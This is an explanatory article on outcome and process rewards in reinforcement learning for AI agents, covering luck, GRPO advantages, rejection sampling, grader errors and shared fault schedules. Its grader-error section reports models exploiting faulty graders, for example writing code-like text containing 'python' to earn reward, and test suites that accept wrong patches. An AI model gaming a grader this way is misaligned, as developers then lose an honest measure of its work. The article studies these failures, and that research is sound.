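# Outcome-based and process-based reward for AI agents: luck, sound reasoning and step-by-step supervision

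## Outcome rewards, process rewards and luck

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over several steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training code makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score for only the final result, such as whether a customer's order shipped, while a process reward is a score for an individual step, such as whether it made sense to look up the customer's address before booking the courier.

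The choice between outcome and process rewards matters because results depend partly on luck. An agent can do everything right and fail because a server went down, or skip an obvious precaution and still succeed. A grader who looks only at the result will penalize the first attempt and reward the second. Grading the steps can avoid that mistake, but it requires someone who knows what a good step looks like.

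### How a score changes an agent

A language model gives each possible next action a probability, and in this role it is usually called a "policy". A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish (papers mostly write "rollout" or "trajectory"). Training repeats a loop. The agent makes a batch of runs, and the grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each one. The training code then subtracts a baseline, which is the run's expected score. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the run went than expected. The code then adjusts the model so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

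Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods the name REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that raises expected reward. With symbols mostly taken from Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, the policy-gradient formula is

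$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[A_0 u_0 + A_1 u_1 + \dots + A_T u_T\right], \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

- $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the agent earns with those parameters, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to move them to raise that average fastest.
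- $\tau$ is a run, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over the runs that the agent produces in its environment.
- $t$ counts the steps, from 0 to $T$. $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (for a language model, everything in front of it so far) and $a_t$ is the action it took there.
- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient of its logarithm, $u_t$, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely.
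- $A_t$ is the advantage: the reward that came after the action, minus a baseline $b(s_t)$.

So each action contributes a push towards itself, multiplied by how well things went. A negative advantage turns the push around.

The probability of a run is the product of the agent's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Only the agent's factors depend on $\theta$, so the environment's factors drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. A developer can therefore train an agent without knowing how often its tools fail. But the reward, and therefore $A_t$, still depends on whether the tools happened to fail during the run.

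The baseline costs nothing on average, provided it does not depend on which action the agent picked. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

A baseline does change the noise. Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* that without one, a good action in a bad situation can earn much the same reward as a bad action in a good situation.

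Where does the baseline come from? An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does away with the second model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, takes several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For run $i$ in a group with rewards $\mathbf{r}$,

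$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no push at all. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.)

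A run's own reward is part of the group mean, so the baseline is not quite independent of the action. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) shows that, for a group of $G$ runs, including the run's own reward shrinks the average update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation may change the direction, because the divisor also depends on the run's own reward.

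In its basic form, GRPO gives every word and tool call in a run the same advantage. This is crude but workable for a short maths answer. Agents' runs are much longer. Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts them at 10 to 100 or more turns, and often at several hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). One wrong tool call at turn 3 then brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit or blame, and process rewards are one attempt to solve it.

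### One order, scored two ways

Suppose an agent that handles orders for a shop has to ship a lamp to a customer. It can check the stock before booking the shipment, or book straight away. In this invented example, checking first gets the lamp shipped 80% of the time, and skipping the check gets it shipped 60% of the time. Checking first can still fail because the booking tool may be down, and skipping the check often works because most lamps are in stock. Sakib's experiments use a similar simulated back office, with thirteen tools that include a stock check and a shipment scheduler. The grader compares the final state of the records with the correct one, field by field.

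The two runs below could easily happen. Each run gets an outcome reward, and a judge gives each step a process reward of 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not, based only on what the agent could have known at the time.

| Run | What the agent did | What happened | Outcome reward | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the order, checked stock, booked the shipment | The booking tool failed for good | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
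| B | Read the order, booked the shipment without checking | The lamp was in stock and shipped | 1 | 1, 0 |

If these two runs form a GRPO group, the outcome reward gives every action in run A an advantage of −1 and every action in run B an advantage of +1, so this update makes skipping the check more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. It pools all the step scores in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each step's advantage is the sum of its own adjusted score and those of the steps after it. The five scores here have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so a 1 becomes +0.5 and the 0 becomes −2. The steps of run A get advantages of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and those of run B get −1.5 and −2, so training now favours the stock check. But reading the order in run B, a good step, gets −1.5 because of the mistake that followed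 it. Scoring the steps doesn't determine how to divide credit among them, and every value in the process column depends on a judge who knows that stock checks are worth making.

The labels "process-based" and "outcome-based" entered this debate in 2022. In April of that year Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, published an essay in which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun urged developers to supervise process rather than outcomes, mainly for safety. In one of their examples, a developer trains an AI to advise on business decisions. The developer could train it on business returns, so that it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly. Ought treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and expected most systems to fall between them.

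In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, in this case grade-school maths. Ought thanks Uesato in its essay for discussions and for comments on a draft. Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" to cover both rewards and training a model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

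They also compared two kinds of trained grader that recur throughout later work. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score the steps, and theirs learned from human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The two differ in what their training labels record. An ORM can score a partial solution, but that score still estimates the chance that the final answer will be right.

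### Good decisions and good outcomes

The idea that run A was better handled than run B is much older than machine learning. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with three statements of it. In 1662, the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained that people blame someone who acted as wisely as circumstances allowed when chance spoils the result. The other two statements come from decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty. Brown, Kahr and Peterson wrote in 1974 that decision makers "cannot infallibly be graded by their results". In 1984, Ward Edwards wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds when one makes it.

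By that standard, checking the stock is the better choice, assuming the check uses almost no resources. Run A's failure doesn't change what the odds were when the agent made its decision.

Baron and Hershey explain that it is often sensible to consider the result when judging a decision. A judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can treat a disaster as a clue that something was wrong with the decision, which is why space-shuttle accidents lead to inquiries. Results can also teach a person the odds for next time. For example, drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of how many are red, though drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back teaches nothing because the proportion is already known. Outcome bias occurs when neither reason applies and the judge, who already knows everything the decision maker knew, still rates the same decision higher because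 it turned out well. Baron and Hershey found this bias in their experiments.

Outcome-based training is closer to the case of the unfamiliar deck. The training code isn't given the success rates of two actions, say 80% and 60%, so it has to estimate them from results. Edwards's point therefore counts against reading much into a single run, but much less against averaging ten thousand runs. A person or model that scores single steps after seeing the result is in a different position, because it may already have enough information to judge the step.

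### What goes by the name of luck

Writers on reinforcement learning use "luck" loosely, and the cures differ depending on what they mean.

Luck sometimes comes from **chance in the environment**. A tool may fail, a market may move, or a stock record may be out of date. Sakib's simulator deliberately produces such faults, including errors that go away on a retry, outages that last for the rest of the run, and truncated lists. The grader can also make mistakes. If it wrongly fails one of eight correct runs, GRPO with Sakib's settings gives that run an advantage of −2.47 and each of the other seven +0.35, although only the grader's error distinguishes them.

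An agent's reward can also depend on what other people do. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, imagine Alice, a beginner at football who plays badly but wins because a team-mate she has never met turns out to be excellent. Simple outcome-based training would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. An ordinary baseline doesn't help, because before the match nobody could have expected more than an even chance of winning.

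Luck can also mean **chance in the agent's own later steps**. A language model picks its actions partly at random, according to the probabilities in its policy. The agent might check the stock correctly, then enter the wrong postcode three steps later. The order goes to the wrong address, and an outcome-based reward penalizes the stock check along with the mistake.

Authors disagree about whether this second sort is luck at all. Mesnard and colleagues say it is: to judge one action, they want to separate its effect from outside factors and from whatever the agent did afterwards. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, draw the line elsewhere. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", who moves after each of the agent's moves. Leaving out the discount that some methods apply to later rewards, they split the total reward $G$ of a run into

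$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $V(s_0)$ is the average reward from the starting point, $A$ is how much each of the agent's actions raised or lowered the expected reward (skill), and $B$ is the same change for each of nature's moves (luck). In a fair lottery, choosing the numbers contributes nothing to $A$, and the whole jackpot comes from $B$. On this account, the wrong postcode counts as bad skill.

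The disagreement is mostly about what is being judged, since the later slip is bad luck to someone scoring the stock check but the agent's own doing to someone scoring the agent. Sakib uses the narrower sense of luck, defining the luck share as the fraction of the variance in an agent's rewards on a task that is explained by chance events in its environment. He adds that the remainder isn't pure skill, because the same fault can make one run fail and leave another unharmed, depending on how the agent responds.

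People also call it luck when an agent reaches **a correct answer by faulty reasoning**. The shop's agent might look up the wrong product code, read that the item is in stock, and ship the lamp, which happens to be in stock too. In maths, two errors can cancel out. Uesato and colleagues measure this with the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems in which the written reasoning contains at least one wrong step. They single out these cases because they are hard to catch, since a program that checks final answers can discard solutions with wrong answers but will accept these.

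An outcome reward can reinforce faulty reasoning even when every tool works and the grader makes no mistakes, and more data only sometimes corrects this. Chance in the environment and in later steps raises the reward on some runs and lowers it on others, so much of its effect averages out over many runs of the same task. Faulty reasoning that works only occasionally will also earn less than sound reasoning over many runs, as any worse action does. But faulty reasoning that gets the right answer on every training task earns full reward each time, just as sound reasoning would, so an outcome reward can't distinguish the two, however many runs are added.

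## Deciding whether luck will mislead training

A single unlucky run counts against a sound choice, but the average update still favours whichever choice succeeds more often. Whether luck will mislead training depends on how many runs involve the choice and on whether the training method preserves that average, which some common methods don't.

### One run and the average of many

The shop's agent gets the lamp shipped 80% of the time if it checks the stock first and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose it currently checks in half of its runs. Its expected reward is then 0.7, which serves as the baseline, so a success gets an advantage of +0.3 and a failure gets −0.7, whatever the agent chose. Averaged over many runs, the two choices come apart:

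$$\text{check: } 0.8(0.3) + 0.2(-0.7) = +0.10 \qquad \text{skip: } 0.6(0.3) + 0.4(-0.7) = -0.10$$

So training makes checking more likely on average, but 40% of single-run updates push the agent the wrong way, towards skipping. This happens when the agent checks and fails (10% of all runs) or skips and still succeeds (30%).

Comparing runs is of limited help. If the training code compares one run that checks with one that skips checking, the checking run wins 32% of the time, the skipping run wins 12%, and they tie 56%. In a group of eight runs, four of each kind, checking comes out ahead 60% of the time and skipping 15%. Skipping comes out ahead slightly more often than in the one-to-one comparison because ties are rarer.

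How many runs would settle it? With $n$ runs of each kind, the standard error of the measured gap (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sqrt{(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)/n}$. At 40 runs of each, this is 0.1, so the true gap of 0.2 is two standard errors wide and chance will reverse the order only about 2% of the time. For any two success rates $p$ and $q$, the same standard requires

$$n \approx \frac{4\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}{(p-q)^2}$$

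The square in the denominator makes small differences expensive. Telling 80% from 78% takes about 3,300 runs of each.

### Why luck cancels on average

The arithmetic above covers one decision. For a run with many steps, the proof is easiest with the split into skill and luck that Pan and Schölkopf use. Suppose the only reward, $G$, comes at the end. Let $V(s)$ be the average final reward from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the average after the agent takes action $a$ there. Each step changes the run's prospects from $V(s_t)$ to $V(s_{t+1})$, and that change has two parts:

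$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{A_t \text{ (skill)}} + \underbrace{V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{B_t \text{ (luck)}}$$

Adding this up over the whole run makes every intermediate $V$ cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Only the last and the first remain. When the run is over nothing is left to chance, so the last one is simply $G$, and

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t$$

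The luck terms average to zero because $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is, by definition, the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ over everything the environment might do next. $B_t$ is a quantity minus its own average. For the lamp, treating everything after the agent's choice as the environment's doing, the numbers are:

| Choice and result | Average | Skill | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, shipped | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 1 |
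| Checked, failed | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Skipped, shipped | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Skipped, failed | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |

Luck is much larger than skill in every row, but it averages to zero. An agent that checks ships the lamp four times out of five. Luck adds 0.2 to its reward each time it succeeds and subtracts 0.8 each time it fails, so the gains (0.8 × 0.2) exactly offset the losses (0.2 × 0.8). Luck also averages to zero when the agent skips the check.

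The training code can't see this split. It multiplies the push towards each action, $u_t$, by $G - b$, where $b$ is the baseline. Substituting the decomposition for $G$ shows what happens on average to the push at step $t$:

- The starting average and all skill and luck from earlier steps are already fixed when the agent acts, so they drop out on average, just as the baseline does.
- Skill at later steps averages to zero over the agent's later choices, because $V$ is the average of $Q$ over those choices.
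- Luck at step $t$ and afterwards averages to zero over the environment's responses, whatever the agent did.

One term survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G - b)\,u_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s_t,a_t)\,u_t\right]$$

Luck therefore adds noise to the update without changing its average. The proof applies when the runs come from the current version of the agent and the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Sakib shows that the average reward of the other runs in a group is such a baseline, even if the same faults affect all the runs.

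### When a correct average is not enough

Each update changes which runs the agent produces next, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a task with no luck in the environment, where one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. The experiment used a baseline of −1, below both rewards, so whichever action the agent tried became more likely. It also used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates after rare actions. Out of 100 training runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, with the share rising as the steps got larger. With a baseline between 0 and 1, every update would have moved towards the better action.

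The plain method is safer. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that it converges to the best action despite noisy rewards in "bandits", tasks where the agent makes a single choice over and over. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size. Both results concern long-run behavior, and a language model that acts over hundreds of steps faces a very different task from a bandit. Still, they suggest that chance alone is unlikely to mislead training if the developer uses a sensible baseline and plenty of runs.

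Even when the average reward is accurate, a good habit can go unrewarded because of how the agent uses it. If the agent checks the stock, reads that there are no lamps left and books the shipment anyway, checking earns no more than skipping the check. This looks like bad luck, but more runs won't fix it. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in two tasks where a model must gather information before answering. The reward rose during training while the quality of the model's information-gathering stalled or fell. Good information-gathering correlated much more strongly with reward when fixed rules or a stronger model took over updating beliefs.

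### Too few runs

Bay and Yearick (2026) report in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that developers usually set the group size at 8 or 16 by convention, well short of the 80 runs that the stock check needs. Using a dataset of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect and so contribute no update.

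Small groups can be enough, because training combines evidence from many of them. If the shop has thousands of different orders and checking the stock helps with most of them, the evidence for checking accumulates. But evidence is scarce for rare choices and for precautions against rare failures. Suppose that runs always succeed when the agent backs up a database before changing it, and that one run in 1,000 fails when it skips the backup. By the formula above, a developer needs about 4,000 runs of each kind to see the difference. A few hundred runs would probably include no failures, and if the reward also penalizes time, backing up would appear only to lower the reward.

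The extreme case is learning from a single run. Some agents do this without changing their parameters, by writing themselves a lesson after each task and reading it before the next. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether luck in one run affects later choices through such lessons. He built 256 simulated tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%, a gap wide enough that no single further result could reverse the ranking. In a scripted previous run, the better tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model was then given the log and the lesson and chose a tool.

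Across 11 models, models in the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was concentrated in six of the models. It was about 18 percentage points when the log lacked a statement that failures were independent of each other, and about 4 when the log included one. Without that statement, switching tools is not clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could be a sign that the tool is currently broken. But the lesson added no evidence beyond the log and the reported failure, and models given an irrelevant note almost never switched.

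Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices to 7.5%. A single instruction for both successes and failures, which also let the model answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

### Copying only the best runs

For part of their training, many developers use rejection sampling instead of calculating advantages. They collect runs, keep the good ones and train a model to imitate them. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the developers had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, then fine-tuned another model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

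Imitating successful runs certainly copies luck. If the shop's agent checks half the time, it will have skipped the check in three out of every seven successful runs. Imitation still improves the agent, because it checked in the other four. The probability of checking rises from 50% to 57%, and the success rate from 70% to 71.4%. Ten rounds, each with fresh runs, would bring checking to about 95%.

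Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of pass/fail successes can never lower the success rate, whatever the role of chance. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, which for the lamp is $(0.1/0.7)^2$, or about 2%. The usual problem is that improvement is slow. In Russo's example, with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one. He also shows that the first small step of imitation points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient, so the two methods differ less than they seem.

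The guarantee assumes perfect imitation, and luck makes imperfect imitation riskier. Successful runs come from easier conditions than the agent will face. Few of them include a broken booking tool, so the agent gets little practice dealing with one.

The main danger is when rewards are graded rather than pass/fail and the developer keeps only runs above a threshold. For example, an agent might choose between a sure 6 points and a coin flip for 10 or 0. The sure option is better on average, 6 points to 5. But a developer who keeps only runs that score 8 or more will keep only winning coin flips, so the trained agent will gamble every time. Collecting more data makes this result more certain. If the agent started by choosing each option half the time, its average score falls from 5.5 to 5.

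Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. They studied models that learn to predict which action preceded a given total reward $g$, and that a user then asks for a high one. With unlimited data, such a model chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

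where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. An action gains probability if it makes the requested score more likely, and its average score doesn't enter the formula. In one of their examples, a sure reward just below 1 loses completely to a gamble that almost always pays nothing, because only the gamble ever pays exactly 1. They conclude that the method is reliable only where the environment is nearly free of chance.

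Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same failure in a trained model. They simplified the puzzle game 2048 so that creating a tile worth 128 counted as a win. A model trained to imitate high-reward games won about 60% of the time, and increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, made no difference. They also proved that an agent can reliably reach a goal by imitating runs that reached it only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no information about how the chance events turned out. "Scored 10 on the coin flip" does not meet this condition. They then grouped runs by behaviour, ignoring the chance events, and replaced each run's score with its group's average, which raised the win rate to about 80%.

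Some developers nonetheless use thresholds to train agents. *EvolveSearch* (2025) describes a search agent whose developers kept only runs at or above a set reward. In *AgenticRAG-R1*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) rank the runs in a batch and discard those at the bottom. Their ranking formula gives extra weight to good runs on tasks with widely varying rewards. Their agent answers questions from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the variation in rewards probably comes mostly from the agent. If the tools were unreliable, the same formula would favour good runs on the tasks where luck matters most.

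A threshold can sometimes help. In Russo's simulation with 100 options, moderately high thresholds sped up learning because the one really good option cleared them far more reliably than the others. Even higher thresholds began to favour options with poor average scores and large variation. Russo also gives a safe alternative, scaling scores to between 0 and 1 and keeping each run with a probability equal to its score. In the coin-flip example, this keeps 60% of the sure runs and 50% of the gambles, so the agent shifts towards the sure option.

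### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would be a harmless change of scale if the divisor were always the same, but it varies between groups. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows how the division causes problems when an agent has to forecast a chance event.

Suppose a shipment has an 80% chance of arriving, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so an agent maximizes its expected score by stating its true belief. A group contains four forecasts of 80% and four of 90%, all about the same shipment. The 90% forecasts get an advantage of +0.059 if the shipment arrives and −0.347 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.8 × 0.059 − 0.2 × 0.347, or about −0.02, so training correctly discourages them. But if each advantage is divided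 by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.059 when the shipment arrives and 0.347 when it doesn't, the two advantages become +1 and −1, and the average becomes +0.6. Training now strongly favours the overconfident forecasts, because the penalty when they miss is no larger than the gain when the shipment arrives.

In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and by about 4 without it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training forecasting agents, leaves out the division for this reason.

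Whether larger groups help depends on whether the runs share the same luck. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, when the runs in a group are independent, the error in the update's direction shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. In forecasting, every run in a group faces the same event, so the divisor depends on how that event turned out, no matter how large the group is.

For pass/fail tasks with independent runs, such as the lamp task, the distortion is milder. Bay and Yearick explain that in large groups the division makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The two rise together, so training on any single task still favors checking the stock. But the division changes the balance between tasks. An extra percentage point of success counts for 2.3 times as much on a task the agent completes 95% or 5% of the time as on one it completes half the time. The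 division could therefore determine whether training reinforces a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. One reason to keep it is that in Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, performance on the hardest tasks improved with the division and stalled without it. For an agent that must give honest probabilities, though, the case for dropping it is strong.

### Graders that err in one direction

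A grader that makes one kind of mistake more often than the other does surprisingly little harm if its mistakes are random. Say that it wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of failed runs and wrongly fails a fraction $m$ of successful ones, regardless of what the agent did. A choice with a true success rate of $p$ then earns an average reward of

$$f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

The baseline removes the first term, and the second term preserves the order of the choices as long as $f + m$ is below 1. With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, checking the stock earns 0.76 on average and skipping the check earns 0.62. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, and the number of runs needed rises from 40 of each to about 85 of each.

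*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of reward errors and found that models often tolerate a lot of random noise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. But the tolerance varies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

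Averaging fails when the grader's mistakes depend on the agent's choice. Suppose the booking tool issues a confirmation number even for lamps that are out of stock, and the grader accepts the number as proof of shipment. If the grader therefore passes three quarters of the failed runs that skipped the check, skipping earns an average reward of 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9, while checking still earns 0.8. Each additional run then makes the agent more likely to learn to skip the check.

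Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a grader for arithmetic problems to see how they affected training. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word did more harm. When the grader passed anything containing "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word, but it stopped improving too early. The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

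Rule-based maths checkers tend to reject correct answers, while software tests tend to accept wrong programs. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the maths answers that the checkers had rejected were correct. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, 28.5% had tests that a determined attacker could pass with a patch known to be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that experiments on reward noise usually flip rewards at random, whereas a real test suite has fixed gaps, so it accepts the same wrong program every time.

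A gap in the grader does harm only if the agent finds it and gains reward from it. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8 points and left accuracy on new problems unchanged. To find out whether a grader's errors depend on the agent's choices, developers can regrade a sample of runs by hand and compare the error rates for different choices. If the grader wrongly passes 20% of failed runs whether or not the agent checked the stock, more runs will make up for the errors. If it passes 5% of the failed runs in which the agent checked and 75% of those in which it didn't, the developers need to fix the grader first.

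## Measuring luck and removing it from outcome rewards

The methods in this section keep the outcome reward but remove some of the luck from it. Each has drawbacks, so a developer who suspects that luck is slowing an agent's training can benefit from first measuring how much luck the reward contains.

### Measuring the luck share

Sakib measures the luck share, the fraction of the variance in rewards due to chance events in the environment, using a simulator in which he controls those events. A "schedule" fixes all the chance events in a run: which tool calls fail, which lists are cut short, and whether the grader makes a mistake. For each task, he draws eight schedules and runs the same version of the agent eight times under each. Runs under the same schedule can still end differently because the agent picks its actions partly at random.

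The 64 rewards then split into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance of the average reward from one schedule to another, $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the average variance among runs under the same schedule, and $\lambda$ is the luck share.

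Suppose the booking tool never works in two of the eight schedules, so all 16 of those runs fail to ship the lamp. Under each of the other six schedules, seven runs out of eight succeed. The variance within a schedule averages 0.094, and the variance of the eight schedule averages is 0.164. But averages of eight runs would have a variance of about 0.094/8, or 0.012, even if the schedules made no difference. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.152 due to the environment, so the luck share is 0.152/(0.152 + 0.094), or 62%.

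In Sakib's simulator, where a quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault, the luck share averaged 33–38% over 16 tasks before training and 44–53% after it. The share probably rose because the agent made fewer mistakes of its own while faults stayed equally common.

These figures don't measure how much luck real agents face. Sakib's first version of the simulator gave a luck share of only 3%, which is about what the method yields when the environment contributes nothing, because it rounds negative estimates up to zero. He then fixed several defects, added longer outages and chose a mix of faults that produced a noticeable amount of luck.

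A developer can use the luck share $\lambda$ to estimate the gain from comparing runs under the same schedule. The difference between two runs' rewards has a variance of $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ if each run has its own schedule, but only $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ if they share one. Matching that precision with separate schedules takes $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as many comparisons, which is about 1.5 times as many at a luck share of 35% and twice as many at 50%. If runs take little compute, doing more of them may be simpler than rebuilding the simulator.

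### False contrasts from the grader

Graders add luck of their own. Under GRPO, a group of eight correct runs should contribute nothing to training. But if the grader wrongly fails each correct run with a probability of 10%, it gives all eight the same mark only 43% of the time ($0.9^8 + 0.1^8$). In the other 57% of such groups, it creates a false contrast. For a group of $G$ runs and an error rate of $q$, the probability is

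$$1 - (1-q)^G - q^G$$

Even an error rate of 2% affects 15% of all-correct groups of eight. Sakib trained agents at a 10% error rate and counted false contrasts in 2,080 of 3,726 such groups (55.8%).

The usual GRPO formula makes these contrasts large. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct runs, the mean reward is 0.875, so that run falls short by 0.875. The standard deviation is only 0.354, because the other seven rewards are identical. Dividing the shortfall by the standard deviation gives the advantage of −2.47 mentioned earlier, while a failed run in an evenly split group gets about −0.94. The grader is equally likely to wrongly fail any of the eight runs, so these penalties cancel out over many groups, but each one is noise. They also become more common as the agent improves, since more of its groups are all correct.

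If the grader's mistakes are independent from one grading to the next, grading each run three times and taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of false contrasts from 57% to about 20%. This won't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

### Giving every run in a group the same luck

Another remedy is to give every run in a group the same schedule of faults. If the booking tool is down for one run, it is down for all eight, so no run scores lower because of worse luck. Researchers have used this method, called "common random numbers", to compare alternatives in simulations since the 1950s. Each group gets a new schedule, so the agent still meets many different faults during training.

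It is hard to decide which events count as the same when runs take different actions. If the fourth tool call failed in every run, an agent that checks the stock first would lose a different call from one that doesn't. Sakib instead ties each random draw to the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times the agent has already made that request. The first attempt to ship a particular order then meets the same fault in every run, no matter when the agent makes it. Free text in the request doesn't affect the draw, so the agent can't avoid an outage by rewording.

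Sakib tested the method on Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, in his simulated back office. He trained one set of agents with tool faults and another with a grader that failed 10% of correct runs. Each set had three agents with shared schedules and three with separate ones, and each agent received 19,200 training runs. He registered his criteria for success in advance, although he had already completed one pilot run, which he disclosed and included.

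| | Tool faults | Grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final success, shared schedules | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Final success, separate schedules | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Difference in each pair of agents, in points | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |
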